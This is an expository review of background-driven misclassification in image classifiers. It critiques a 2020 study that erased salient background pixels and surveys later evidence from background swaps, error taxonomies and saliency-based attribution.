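# Background pixels as a cause of CNN misclassification, and erasing them with saliency maps

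## How a classifier comes to depend on the background

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "ship", "plane" or "cat". For most of the past decade, the standard kind has been the convolutional neural network (CNN). Training on labelled examples sets its millions of numerical weights, which determine the label it gives. A CNN may misclassify an image because two classes look alike, as cats and dogs do, or because of pixels outside the object. For example, it may label a ship under a large pale sky "plane" because planes in the training pictures often appeared against sky.

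Bennett and Min (2020), in *Causal Explanations of Image Misclassifications*, called this second cause "non-essential information interference". They proposed finding the responsible pixels with a saliency map, which scores each pixel by its estimated influence on the output, then blanking those pixels out and classifying the image again. Whether this remedy can work depends on how the background affects the classifier's decision.

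### From pixels to a label

A digital colour image is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A CNN passes this grid through a stack of layers. In a convolutional layer, a small filter, often three pixels by three, slides over the grid and computes a weighted sum of the numbers beneath it at every position. These sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour. Later layers take the earlier maps as input and respond to larger patterns, such as a hull, a wing or rippled water. Because the same filter is applied at every position, water produces much the same response in a corner of the picture as in the middle.

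The last convolutional layer typically outputs many maps on a coarse grid, such as the 2,048 maps of 7 by 7 positions that *Wise-SrNet* (2021) uses as its example. Most CNNs designed since the VGG family then replace each map with the mean of its values (49 in this example), an operation from *Network In Network* (2013) called global average pooling. For a map that responds to water, the mean reflects how much water the picture contains but not where it is.

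Each class then receives a score, a weighted sum of these averages. Write f(k, p) for the value of map k at position p, and w(c, k) for the weight from map k to class c. The score of class c, with N positions in the grid, is

S(c) = (1/N) Σ M(c, p), summed over all positions p,

where M(c, p) = Σ w(c, k) f(k, p), summed over all maps k.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* that this form is useful because M(c, p) gives the contribution of one position to one class. The score S(c) is the average of those contributions. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, P(c) = exp(S(c)) / Σ exp(S(j)), where the sum runs over all classes j. The class with the highest probability becomes the label.

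A large background can outweigh a small object even when each position on the object counts for more. As an invented example, suppose a ship covers 6 of the 49 positions, and each of them adds 20 points to "ship" relative to "plane". Sky fills the other 43, and each of those adds 4 points to "plane" relative to "ship". The totals are 120 points for "ship" and 172 for "plane", so "plane" leads by 52, or 1.06 after dividing by 49. If these are the only two classes, softmax gives "plane" a probability of 74%, even though a ship position counts five times as much as a sky position. The ship would have to cover at least nine positions for the classifier to label the image correctly.

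If the sky contributed nothing, the same six positions would give "ship" a probability of 92%. The misclassification is therefore a background-driven error, meaning one that would not have occurred with a neutral background.

In real networks this sum is only approximate, because a position in the last layer usually depends on a large part of the picture. A "sky" position may also contain information about the ship. To make the sum exact, Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built BagNet, a CNN that bases each position on one small patch and averages the class evidence from all patches. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, from images of 224 by 224, the correct label was among BagNet's top five 87.6% of the time. Its scores also correlated at 0.88 with those of VGG-16, a widely used CNN. In VGG-16, parts of the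 image more than 30 pixels apart hardly interacted. Deeper and more accurate networks combined distant parts more, so the sum describes them less accurately.

A large background outweighs a small object only if the classifier has learned during training to rely on what the background contains. For example, the forest behind a deer had little effect on BagNet's classification.

Averaging explains only part of the dependence on the background. Global max pooling keeps only the highest value in each feature map, which limits but does not remove the influence of a wide sky. *Multi-resolution Outlier Pooling for Sorghum Classification* (2021) argues intuitively that averaging suits features spread evenly over an image, while maxima suit sparse ones. But *Needles in Haystacks* (2019) tested CNNs on tiny objects in large images and found that the choice of pooling mattered only when the object was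 very small relative to the image. Below a certain object-to-image ratio, the networks failed to generalise at all, though more training data lowered that limit.

### Why training attaches weight to water and sky

Training adjusts the network's weights in many small steps. The procedure computes a loss for each labelled image, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability, then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. Neither the label "ship" nor the loss identifies which pixels show the ship. If most ships in the training set float on water, increasing the weight between the feature map that responds to water and the "ship" output lowers the loss, and so does increasing the weight for the map that responds to hulls. The network learns to associate sky with "plane" in the same way.

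A spurious correlation is a link in the training data between a class and a feature that does not define it. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call the resulting decision rules shortcuts, which work on data like the training data and fail elsewhere. Their standard example is a network that recognises cows on grass but misses a cow on a beach. In a toy version, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with stars always at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network learned to classify the shapes by which corner they were in. A test set drawn from the same source as the training set could not have revealed this, because the corner would still have predicted the class.

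A classifier can come to depend on the background even when the object's shape is enough to determine the label. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied this in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Their simplest task represents each image with two numbers, one for shape, which always matches the label, and one for background, which matches it in, say, 95% of the training images. If both weights start at zero and the classifier is trained with the usual logistic loss, the first update raises each weight in proportion to how well its feature agrees with the label on average. This agreement is 1 for shape and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for background, so the background gets nearly as much weight as the shape.

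Further training often fails to shift the balance back to shape, although in principle it could. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this failure to a geometric and a statistical imbalance that a spurious correlation creates in the data. They added an artificial "background colour" to handwritten digits and reversed its link to the label at test time. Accuracy fell steadily as the link in the training data grew stronger.

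*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset of cut-out birds pasted onto photographs of water or land, to study the effect under controlled conditions. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, according to *Just Train Twice* (2021). Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A ResNet-50, another common CNN, reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background. The second figure is called worst-group accuracy, and it matters because the failure barely shows in the average.

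### What counts as background, and when it is non-essential

The foreground is the pixels of the object named by the correct label, and the background is everything else, including other objects. BagNet often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of something greenish, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. The fingers are background even though they touch the fish. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) reports classifiers that associated feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels. The snow is background in a picture labelled as a shovel, but it would be foreground if the correct label were snow.

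Whether background is "non-essential" depends on the label. Cropping the woodland out of a mushroom photo, for example, removes evidence that a mycologist would want, because many species of fungi look alike and differ in where they grow. For this reason, *Danish Fungi 2020* (2021) calls habitat vital for recognising them. *FungiTastic* (Picek, Janoušková and colleagues, 2024) records habitat and substrate for nearly every specimen and notes that such data can make identification more accurate.

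Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) show the opposite case in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, with a cheetah photographed after a snowfall in South Africa. The snow suggests a snow leopard, so a classifier that relies on it will be wrong. They object to calling every regular pairing of object and background spurious, as though it were always harmful, and the fungi support their objection. Woodland is a spurious correlate of a woodland mushroom by the definition above, since it does not make the mushroom what it is, but it is still good evidence for identifying one. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) found in *Noise or Signal* that classifiers can get a fair number of images right from the background alone, so erasing it will probably lose some right answers along with the wrong ones.

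Few datasets mark the object pixel by pixel. Researchers often use a rectangle around the object instead, which also includes some background, such as the sea around a ship.

### The image collections and the newer models

Besides Waterbirds, three datasets supply much of the evidence on background errors. CIFAR-10, which Bennett and Min used, has 60,000 colour images of only 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including ships and planes. ImageNet, in its usual form, has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. ImageNet-A has 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 of those classes, which Hendrycks and colleagues selected because ResNet-50 misclassified them. In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) argue that large, cluttered or unusual backgrounds are an important reason ImageNet-A is difficult.

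Recent experiments often use models other than CNNs. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16. In each layer, self-attention updates every patch with a weighted mixture of all the others, so distant parts of the picture can interact from the first layer. An extra "class token" gathers information in the same way, and the model predicts the label from it. Because a vision transformer need not average over positions, the arithmetic of the ship and the sky does not carry over directly, but training still rewards the use of whatever predicts the label.

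*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduces CLIP, which learns from image captions instead of class labels. CLIP has one network for images, which may be a CNN or a vision transformer, and another for text. It is trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet, so that the two networks give similar outputs for an image and its own caption and dissimilar outputs for mismatched pairs. To classify an image, a user writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a ship", and CLIP chooses the class whose phrase produces the output most similar to the image's, without needing any training on those classes.

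This wider training seems to reduce the problem but not eliminate it. *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, but still found cases where it relied on them. *SwordBench* (2026) notes that CLIP's accuracy also drops on animals in uncommon surroundings, such as polar bears on grass. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) cautions that the background may not explain all of such a drop, because confusion between similar classes can also lower accuracy. Larger models that answer questions about images also make errors of this kind, such as concluding that a person is wet because there is a lake nearby (*Escaping the SpuriVerse*, 2025).

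### The procedure and its two claims

Correcting errors by erasure takes five steps. The user first decides whether an error comes from the background or from a likeness between classes. A saliency map then locates the pixels that pushed the score towards the wrong class, and the user erases them by replacing them with something else, such as black or a blur. Next, the network classifies the altered image, and the user compares the result with other erasures of the same size to test whether those particular pixels caused the error. Finally, the user applies the method either to new images whose correct labels are unknown or during training. For the core of this procedure, Bennett and Min claimed that a corrected label after erasure verifies the cause of the error and that erasure reduces misclassifications, which they hoped to achieve "without introducing new misclassifications".

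## The 2020 study that proposed erasing salient background pixels

Bennett and Min wrote *Causal Explanations of Image Misclassifications* as a course project. They trained six CNNs on CIFAR-10: VGG16, ResNet50, GoogLeNet, DenseNet161, MobileNet V2 and Inception V3. They inferred from the pattern of errors on the test images that misclassification had two causes: similarity between classes, which they called "morphological similarity", and interference from non-essential information. They then erased background pixels in two misclassified images to see whether the label would change.

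### How the study counted errors

The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images in each of its ten classes. For each class i, Bennett and Min computed an error rate u(i), the share of its images that a network mislabels. They also computed a conditional rate v(j|i), the share of those mislabelled images that receive the label j. If a network mislabels 40 ships and calls 20 of them planes, u(ship) is 0.04 and v(plane|ship) is 0.5.

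They drew the conditional rates as a "misclassification network", a diagram with one point per class and an arrow from i to j wherever v(j|i) exceeds 0.3. Each class has nine possible wrong labels, so evenly spread errors would give each label a share of 0.11, and the threshold is nearly three times that. The shares for one class add up to 1, so each class can have at most three outgoing arrows. The weighted in-degree d(i) is the sum of the weights on the arrows pointing at class i. It is high when the CNN often gives that class's label to images of other classes.

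### Reading a cause from the direction of errors

Some arrows in these diagrams ran both ways. The networks labelled cats as dogs and dogs as cats, and did the same with cars and trucks. Bennett and Min attributed these symmetric confusions to morphological similarity. They attributed the one-way arrows, from ship to plane and from frog to cat, to interference.

The inference is somewhat plausible, because if a cat looks like a dog, then a dog presumably looks like a cat, whereas a ship under a wide sky can resemble a typical photograph of a plane without the reverse being true. Bennett and Min also expected similarity between classes to show up in all six networks, since any network could pick it up, and interference to vary with what each network happened to learn.

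*Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour* (Hoyt and Owen, 2021) provides a second set of counts for checking the argument from direction. It includes the full confusion matrix of another VGG network on the CIFAR-10 test set, a table of how many images of each class received each label. This network made 641 errors in 10,000 images, almost exactly as many as Bennett and Min's VGG16. The table below applies Bennett and Min's conditional rate to Hoyt and Owen's counts.

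| Classes A and B | A labelled B, out of all errors on A | B labelled A, out of all errors on B | Arrows at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 88 of 152 (0.58) | 68 of 105 (0.65) | both ways |
| car, truck | 19 of 28 (0.68) | 26 of 53 (0.49) | both ways |
| ship, plane | 7 of 21 (0.33) | 36 of 76 (0.47) | both ways |
| frog, cat | 12 of 39 (0.31) | 14 of 152 (0.09) | frog to cat only |

The frog and cat row reproduces the one-way arrow that Bennett and Min found, but the confusion behind it is not one-way at all. The network called 12 frogs cats and 14 cats frogs. The arrow is lopsided because the network made only 39 errors on frogs, so that 12 is a large share of them, and 152 errors on cats, most of which it called dogs. Writing n(i, j) for the number of images of class i that received the label j, and given equal class sizes,

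v(j|i) / v(i|j) = [n(i, j) / n(j, i)] × [u(j) / u(i)].

For frogs and cats this is (12/14) × (152/39), or about 3.3. Nearly all of the asymmetry comes from the second factor, which has nothing to do with how frogs and cats get mistaken for each other. One-way arrows will tend to run from classes with few errors to classes with many.

This probably also explains why the frog-to-cat arrow appeared in all six networks. Bennett and Min attributed the arrow to interference, which they held varies from one network to another, so by their consistency test it should have counted as morphological similarity instead. *Class Interference of Deep Neural Networks* (Diao, Yao and Jiang, 2022) gives class-by-class accuracies for four CNNs on CIFAR-10, and in each one the error rate on cats is 3.2 to 3.8 times the error rate on frogs. With a gap that steady, even equal numbers of mistakes in each direction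 would give a lopsided ratio in every network.

Diao and colleagues suggested that their networks confused cats with frogs during training because many CIFAR-10 pictures are close-ups and a cat's two pointed ears resemble a frog's raised eyes. This is a guess based on looking through the images, but it attributes the confusion to shape, and Bennett and Min's counts give no reason to prefer background as the explanation.

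The ship and plane row is worse for the argument. The arrows run both ways, so the 0.3 rule would assign the pair to morphological similarity, although ship-to-plane was one of the study's two main examples of interference. The raw counts are uneven, but in the opposite direction, since the network misclassified 36 planes as ships but only 7 ships as planes. If it had called just one of those seven ships a truck instead, the share would have fallen to 0.29 and the ship-to-plane arrow would have disappeared.

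### Asymmetry without a background, and background without asymmetry

Even a clean measurement of the direction of confusion would not identify its cause, because similarity itself can be asymmetric. Psychologists have known for decades that people judge an ellipse to be more like a circle than a circle is like an ellipse, and neither shape has a background. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, compared the errors of people and neural networks on distorted photographs from 16 categories. Both made asymmetric confusions, but people had weak asymmetries across many pairs of classes, while the networks had fewer and much stronger ones. Among pairs with any asymmetry, the two directions differed by an average of 0.141 in the networks and 0.042 in people. Caglar and colleagues link the strong asymmetries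 to networks that assign varied images to one dominant class, such as labelling many breeds of dog "Labrador".

Having too few training images of one class can produce the same effect. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) trains a small CNN on four CIFAR-10 classes, with 400 pictures each of cats, dogs and cars but only 90 of trucks. The network then labels 103 of 150 test trucks as cars and 2 of 150 cars as trucks. By Bennett and Min's rule, the arrow from truck to car has a weight of 0.75 and the reverse arrow, at 0.13, falls below the threshold, which would make this a case of interference. Yet Bennett and Min gave cars and trucks as one of their two examples of morphological similarity, and the vehicles look the same in both experiments. The full CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so a shortage cannot explain the arrows that Bennett and Min drew, but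 the textbook's result shows that an arrow can become one-way with no change in the backgrounds.

The converse fails too, because the background can cause symmetric errors. On Waterbirds, a dataset of cut-out birds placed on land and water backgrounds, a classifier that relies on the background will label waterbirds on land as landbirds and landbirds on water as waterbirds. A diagram of its errors would have arrows in both directions, so Bennett and Min's rule would attribute the errors to the birds' shapes.

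### Whether interference varies between networks

The idea that interference depends on the network has better support. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, searched each CIFAR-10 image for the 5% of pixels that mattered most to a given CNN's classification and masked the rest. One ResNet18 still classified 94.8% of the masked images correctly, although people could make little sense of them. On the same masked images, VGG16 was correct for only 27.5%, and a second ResNet18, identical except for its random initialization, for 25.8%. Networks can evidently use quite different pixels to reach the same labels.

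That second ResNet18 also complicates the comparison across designs. Bennett and Min had one network of each kind, so when an arrow appeared in only some diagrams, they could not tell whether the design or chance in training was responsible. The remnants that Carter and colleagues found were scattered pixels with no recognisable content, so a network's dependence on irrelevant pixels may not correspond to a category such as "sky".

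Consistent errors across networks do not establish that two classes look alike. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with thirteen different methods and compared their mistakes with those of human annotators. The classifiers tended to make the same mistakes as each other and different ones from people. This held when they varied the architecture among ResNet, VGG and Inception. Six networks trained on the same 50,000 pictures are exposed to the same spurious correlations, and they may all learn the same one.

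Bennett and Min tried a more direct comparison. They computed ratios of class scores for the two supposed kinds of error and used t-tests to check whether the averages differed by more than chance would produce. The tests did not separate the two causes, which leaves open whether they are distinct. But the ratio of two class scores was a poor measure for this purpose because it does not show where in the image the evidence lay. A class score is a total over the whole image, and the same total can come from a stretch of sky or from a hull that looks like a fuselage.

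Human judgements would have been a more useful check on morphological similarity, and a suitable collection already existed. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019) reports about 51 judgements per image from 2,571 people, who sorted the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images into the ten classes. If many of them called a particular frog a cat, the image is ambiguous and there is little need to look for interference. If they all called it a frog, the network's error needs another explanation, which may not be the background.

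### The erasure procedure, line by line

The part of the study that later sections of this subject turn on is a short algorithm for a misclassified image.

1. Compute a saliency map of the image.
2. Select the pixels with the highest 5% of scores.
3. Draw a box around each selected pixel.
4. Spare any pixel in a box that belongs to the object.
5. Set the remaining pixels in the boxes to 0.
6. Classify the altered image with the same network.

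Bennett and Min give no size for the boxes, which greatly affects how much of such a small image they cover. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, so the top 5% is 51 pixels. If each box is 3 by 3 pixels and none overlap, the boxes cover 51 × 9 = 459 pixels, or 45% of the image. Boxes of 5 by 5 would have to overlap, because without overlap they would need 1,275 pixels, more than the image contains. If the salient pixels instead form one solid block of about 7 by 7, boxes of 3 by 3 extend it by one pixel on each side, to 9 by 9, which is 8% of the image.

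Sparing the object also changes how much the procedure erases. If most of the salient pixels lie on the ship, it erases only the parts of the boxes that extend past the ship's edge. If most lie in the sky, it erases nearly everything in the boxes. Sparing the object is a sensible precaution because it prevents the procedure from "correcting" an image by blacking out a misleading part of the ship. But it requires an outline of the ship, which CIFAR-10 does not provide, and someone has to know that the ship is the object to spare. This is not a problem when explaining a known error, but using the procedure on a new image whose label is in doubt would require already knowing the label.

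### Two ships out of 643 errors

Bennett and Min demonstrated the algorithm on two images of ships that VGG16 had misclassified. After erasure, VGG16 labelled both correctly. They reported no results for other images or classes, or for the other five networks.

The error rates they list for VGG16 imply about 643 misclassified images in the test set of 10,000, including 36 ships. The two images in the demonstration are therefore 0.3% of this network's errors and about one in eighteen of its errors on ships. Two successes in two attempts are weak evidence of the fix rate, the share of misclassified images that erasure corrects. Even if the images were chosen at random, which is seldom true of images that illustrate a method, a method that fixes only 22% of errors would succeed on both about one time in twenty.

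Bennett and Min asked whether erasure would introduce new errors, but they reported no test on images that VGG16 already classified correctly. The study therefore gives no harm rate, meaning the share of correct classifications that erasure turns wrong. VGG16 classified about 9,357 images correctly, nearly fifteen for every error. If erasure were applied to the whole test set and fixed all 643 errors, a harm rate of 6.9% would cancel the gain. If it fixed half of them, a harm rate of 3.4% would cancel it.

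The abstract's claim that erasure reduces misclassification is true for two images. Its claim to verify the cause is less well supported. The label changed when black boxes replaced part of the background, which is consistent with the background having caused the error. But the network may have reacted to the boxes themselves, or the image may have been so close to the boundary between two classes that erasing any large area would have changed the label. The study did not include a control erasure of equal area elsewhere in the background, which could have distinguished between these explanations.

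The study was a course project and should not be held to the standard of a full evaluation, and the paper acknowledges many of these limitations. It describes its distinction between the two causes as qualitative. It leaves a quantitative version, the tuning and generalisation of the box method, and the interaction of the two causes to future work. The main problem is the abstract, where a promising demonstration reads like a general result.

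### A larger experiment from the same spring

Two months earlier, Vermeire and Martens (2020) had published a similar idea, with far more data, in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*. Their program divides a photograph into segments of similar pixels. It removes the segment whose removal most raises the score of the correct class relative to the predicted one, then keeps removing segments until the classifier predicts the correct label. They applied it to 2,121 ImageNet photographs that MobileNet V2 had misclassified, with 15 seconds of search for each. Removing segments corrected the label in 1,831 of them (86%).

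That figure is not an estimate of how well Bennett and Min's method would work, because the program uses the correct label to guide its search, tries many combinations and stops when one works. It may also remove parts of the object. Vermeire and Martens ran it on 30 images of tigers that the network had labelled "tiger cat", and it corrected the label for 29. The segments whose removal changed the label were around the tiger's head and striped fur, not in the background. Erasure can therefore correct a label even when the network confused two classes because they look alike, so Bennett and Min's argument depends on their rule of sparing the object.

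One error in the same experiment was a good candidate for interference. The network had labelled a beacon "missile", and the segments the program removed showed clouds behind it that resembled a missile's exhaust plume. Erasing the background did not fix some other errors. When a computer mouse lay on a desk, the network often answered "desk", which is a reasonable label, and in 36 of 57 such pictures the program found no correction in the time allowed. In one photograph of a mouse, Vermeire and Martens removed every segment except those containing the mouse, and the network still did not recognise it.

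### What came after

No direct replication of the two-ship result appears to exist, but later studies have approached the question in other ways. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) describes a similar case from CIFAR-10, in which a CNN labelled a ship "truck". The paper's maps of pixel influence highlight much of the background, which it offers as a possible reason for the error, but it does not erase any pixels to test this. *Where do Models go Wrong?* (2021) reports a test across many misclassified images, but it altered the network rather than the images. Switching off the learned parameters most closely tied to an error improved the predictions more than switching off the same number at random.

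For *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), a panel reviewed one by one the mistakes that strong classifiers still made on ImageNet, rather than inferring causes from pairs of classes. The panel sorted the mistakes into confusions between similar classes, confusions with similar objects that have no ImageNet label of their own, untypical examples of a class, and spurious correlations. In one spurious correlation, a classifier answered "desktop computer" for a scene with a mouse, a desk and a monitor but no computer. Both of Bennett and Min's causes are recognisable in this scheme. The reviewers warned that some images could fit more than one category, because judgements of similarity and context are subjective. An unusual ship under a large sky, for example, might well fit both the untypical and the spurious categories.

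## Finding out how many errors come from the background

The number of errors caused by the background limits how much erasing it can help. Bennett and Min did not estimate that number. Other researchers have estimated it by swapping backgrounds, sorting errors into categories, and mapping the image regions that supported a wrong label. They attribute roughly 8% to 14% of errors on ordinary ImageNet photographs to the background. Changing the background can still lower accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, partly because it also removes backgrounds that were helping the classifier.

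### Swapping backgrounds

Xiao and colleagues built a test called ImageNet-9 from ImageNet photographs, which they grouped into nine broad classes: dogs, birds, vehicles, reptiles, carnivores, insects, instruments, primates and fish. They kept 450 test images per class, cut out the objects with GrabCut, a standard segmentation program, and discarded bad cut-outs by hand. They made seven altered versions of the images.

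| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged | unchanged |
| Mixed-Same | unchanged | from another image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | unchanged | from an image of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | unchanged | from an image of the next class on the list |
| Only-FG | unchanged | black |
| No-FG | blacked out along its outline | unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | covered by a black rectangle | unchanged |
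| Only-BG-T | covered by a repeated strip of background | unchanged |

The paper's main measure, the background gap, is accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Both versions consist of pasted images, so any damage from cutting and pasting should largely cancel out. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet correctly classified 96.2% of the original images, 82.3% of Mixed-Same and 76.3% of Mixed-Rand. Its accuracy was 19.9 points lower on Mixed-Rand than on the originals, but changing the class of the background accounts for only 6.0 of those points.

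The gap ranged from 6 to 14 points across five networks trained on ImageNet, and from 13 to 22 across five trained on only the nine broad classes. ResNet-50 was in both groups, with a gap of 6.0 points when trained on ImageNet and 14.3 when trained on the nine classes, so the same design can depend on backgrounds to very different degrees. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain the difference. Training on finer classes narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more images made no noticeable difference.

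Newer models still show the gap. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) tests three image encoders trained on captioned pictures, each with a simple nine-class classifier on top. Their accuracy was 17 to 19 points lower on Mixed-Rand than on the original images. Subtracting the drop on Mixed-Same leaves a gap of 11 to 12 points. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) found that vision transformers with advanced pre-training, such as DINOv2, had larger gaps than standard CNNs. The model with the smallest gap, 2.4 points, locates the object on its own and masks the rest.

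Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made the classifier predict the background's class. This is a worst-case figure, because the backgrounds in ordinary photographs are not chosen to fool a particular network. The most effective insect background made the classifier label 52% of the non-insect objects as insects, but few backgrounds were nearly as effective.

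Which backgrounds reduce accuracy depends heavily on the object. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background and tested 40 ImageNet classifiers, which had to choose among the eight object labels. The table shows some of the results for half of the classifiers. Each figure is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the same objects on plain grey.

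| Object | Sky | Sea | Grass | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | −5.5 | −36.5 | −44.1 | −51.3 |
| Truck | −0.5 | −21.4 | −18.9 | −6.5 |
| Cat | −6.2 | −23.7 | −23.9 | −13.5 |
| Dog | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.3 | −2.1 |

Changing the background barely affected accuracy on dogs, but accuracy on airplanes fell by half in front of buildings. An average over all classes would hide most of this variation. No background raised accuracy much above its level on plain grey, not even sky behind an airplane.

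Li used these 20 classifiers to find the hardest pairing of the eight objects with the eight backgrounds, then tested it on the other 20 with new photographs. To limit the effect of pasting, Li first pasted every object back onto its own background and excluded any classifier whose score changed by more than eight correct answers out of 800. The 14 remaining classifiers averaged 50.3% accuracy on random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest one. Most of the drop came from airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. These classifiers evidently share some weaknesses, although Bennett and Min expected interference to vary from network to network.

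### Backgrounds that fool and backgrounds that help

Xiao and colleagues compared three predictions for each ImageNet-9 photograph to find out how many of a classifier's existing mistakes the background caused, because a gap in average accuracy does not give that number. They used the object on a random background as a stand-in for the object alone.

| Category | Whole image | Object on a random background | Background alone |
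|---|---|---|---|
| BG Fools | wrong | right | wrong |
| BG+FG Fools | wrong | right | right |
| BG Required | right | wrong | right |
| BG+FG Required | right | wrong | wrong |
| BG Irrelevant | same result as the object | same result as the whole image | either |

Few images fell into "BG Fools", the category closest to a background-driven error. With a network trained on the original nine-class images, about 35% fell into the two "Required" categories, which contain images that the network classified correctly only with their own background. Based on these figures, removing backgrounds indiscriminately would put many correct answers at risk for each error it might fix.

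Both numbers need some correction. ImageNet-9 keeps "BG Fools" low because a nine-way choice is easy, and confusing two breeds of dog does not count as an error. The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 misclassified only 3.8% of the original images, so the background cannot have fooled it on more than that. The 35% is probably too high. A single random background may itself mislead the classifier, and pasting does some damage, so some of these objects would have been recognisable on plain grey.

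### Sorting errors by hand and by rule

Another approach is to examine the errors a classifier makes on unaltered photographs. *When does dough become a bagel?* had five reviewers examine every apparent mistake that ViT-3B, a vision transformer with three billion parameters, made on about 20,000 ImageNet images. They excluded 298 of the 676 apparent mistakes (44%) because the prediction was correct or defensible or the official label was faulty. They attributed 52 of the remaining 378 errors (13.8%) to spurious correlation. The share was 12.9% for a second model, Greedy Soups, and 15.1% in a small sample of ViT-3B's errors on ImageNetV2, a newer test set. In all three cases, more than three-quarters of the errors were confusions between similar things.

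The reviewers attributed an error to spurious correlation if the predicted object was not plausibly in the picture but the surroundings might have suggested it. They did the same if the predicted object was present in some form but did not resemble the labelled one. The second condition can be met without any influence from the background. The reviewers inferred the cause from the picture alone, without testing what the network used.

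They did look for support in the training data by finding, for some of the errors, the ten most similar images. For a picture that ViT-3B wrongly labelled "dishwasher", eight of the ten showed cluttered dishes with no dishwasher in view. For a hammer labelled "shovel", all ten showed shovels standing upright outdoors. No other hammer in the validation set was upright or outdoors, so the hammer's position may have misled the network as much as the setting did.

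*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) replaced the panel with a program and applied it to 962 models. The program first accepts predictions that are correct under a fuller set of labels. It then checks the remaining errors against the panel's categories, from least to most severe. The first category is confusion between similar classes, and the researchers defined 161 groups of such classes by hand. The last is spurious correlation, and the program labels any error that fits no category a "model failure".

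For an error to count as a spurious correlation, the predicted class and a class actually in the image must appear together in at least two other ImageNet images. For example, the program puts a picture of a ski mask misclassified as "ski" in this category, because skis and ski masks often appear together. Spurious correlations accounted for up to 15% of the best models' errors on man-made objects. That share rose with model accuracy, while the share for animals and other organisms stayed roughly constant.

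The rule uses no information about pixels and covers only things with an ImageNet label. Suppose a network calls a ship "plane" because of the sky. The program can classify this error as a spurious correlation only if ships and planes have appeared together in other photographs. It does not test whether the sky caused the error.

The program also agrees poorly with the human panel about which errors come from spurious correlation. Of ViT-3B's 378 errors, the program assigned 31 (8.2%) to this category and the panel assigned 52, but only 7 errors were on both lists. Choosing 31 errors at random would have matched about 4 of the panel's. Of Greedy Soups' 249 errors, the program assigned 22 and the panel 32, with 8 in common, where chance would give about 3. Peychev and colleagues report 73% agreement on the ViT-3B errors that the program could explain, but 192 of those 231 agreements were about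 ordinary confusions between similar classes. They reviewed the 85 disagreements and considered the panel clearly right in only 32, so the panel's classification is not a firm standard either.

The program needs little compute once its labels exist. Collecting the outputs of all 962 models on ImageNet took six days on one graphics card, and the analysis took about another half a day. A new dataset would need new groups of classes and several labels per image.

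On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because ResNet-50 misclassified them, the program attributed at most about 6% of errors on man-made objects to spurious correlation. It left at least half of the errors unexplained even for the best models, so the low figure does not rule out a larger influence from the background. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) computes class scores separately at each position in the image. It finds that many ImageNet-A failures probably arise when the network combines these positions, since some positions still contain evidence for the correct class. In the invented example, 43 positions of sky outweighed the ship's six in the same way, and a rule based on pairs of labels would miss this error.

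### Mapping the region that supported the wrong label

*Concept Regions Matter* combines a saliency map with an outline of the object. Its method, CCI, works on versions of CLIP whose image network is a vision transformer. CCI groups image patches with similar representations into clusters, which may correspond to water, sky or an animal's body.

It then blocks attention to one cluster at a time in every layer, so that no other part of the network can draw on those patches. If the similarity between the image and a class phrase is s normally and s(k) with cluster k blocked, the importance of that cluster is

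w(k) = (s − s(k)) / Σ (s − s(j)), summed over all clusters j.

Because CCI blocks attention instead of painting over pixels, it does not introduce black boxes that might affect the answer.

For each error, CCI maps how important each cluster was to the class that CLIP wrongly predicted. A segmentation program outlines the foreground, and the error counts as background-driven if the map overlaps more with the background. If the map overlaps more with the foreground, a language model judges whether the predicted and correct classes look alike. If it judges that they do, the error counts as fine-grained confusion.

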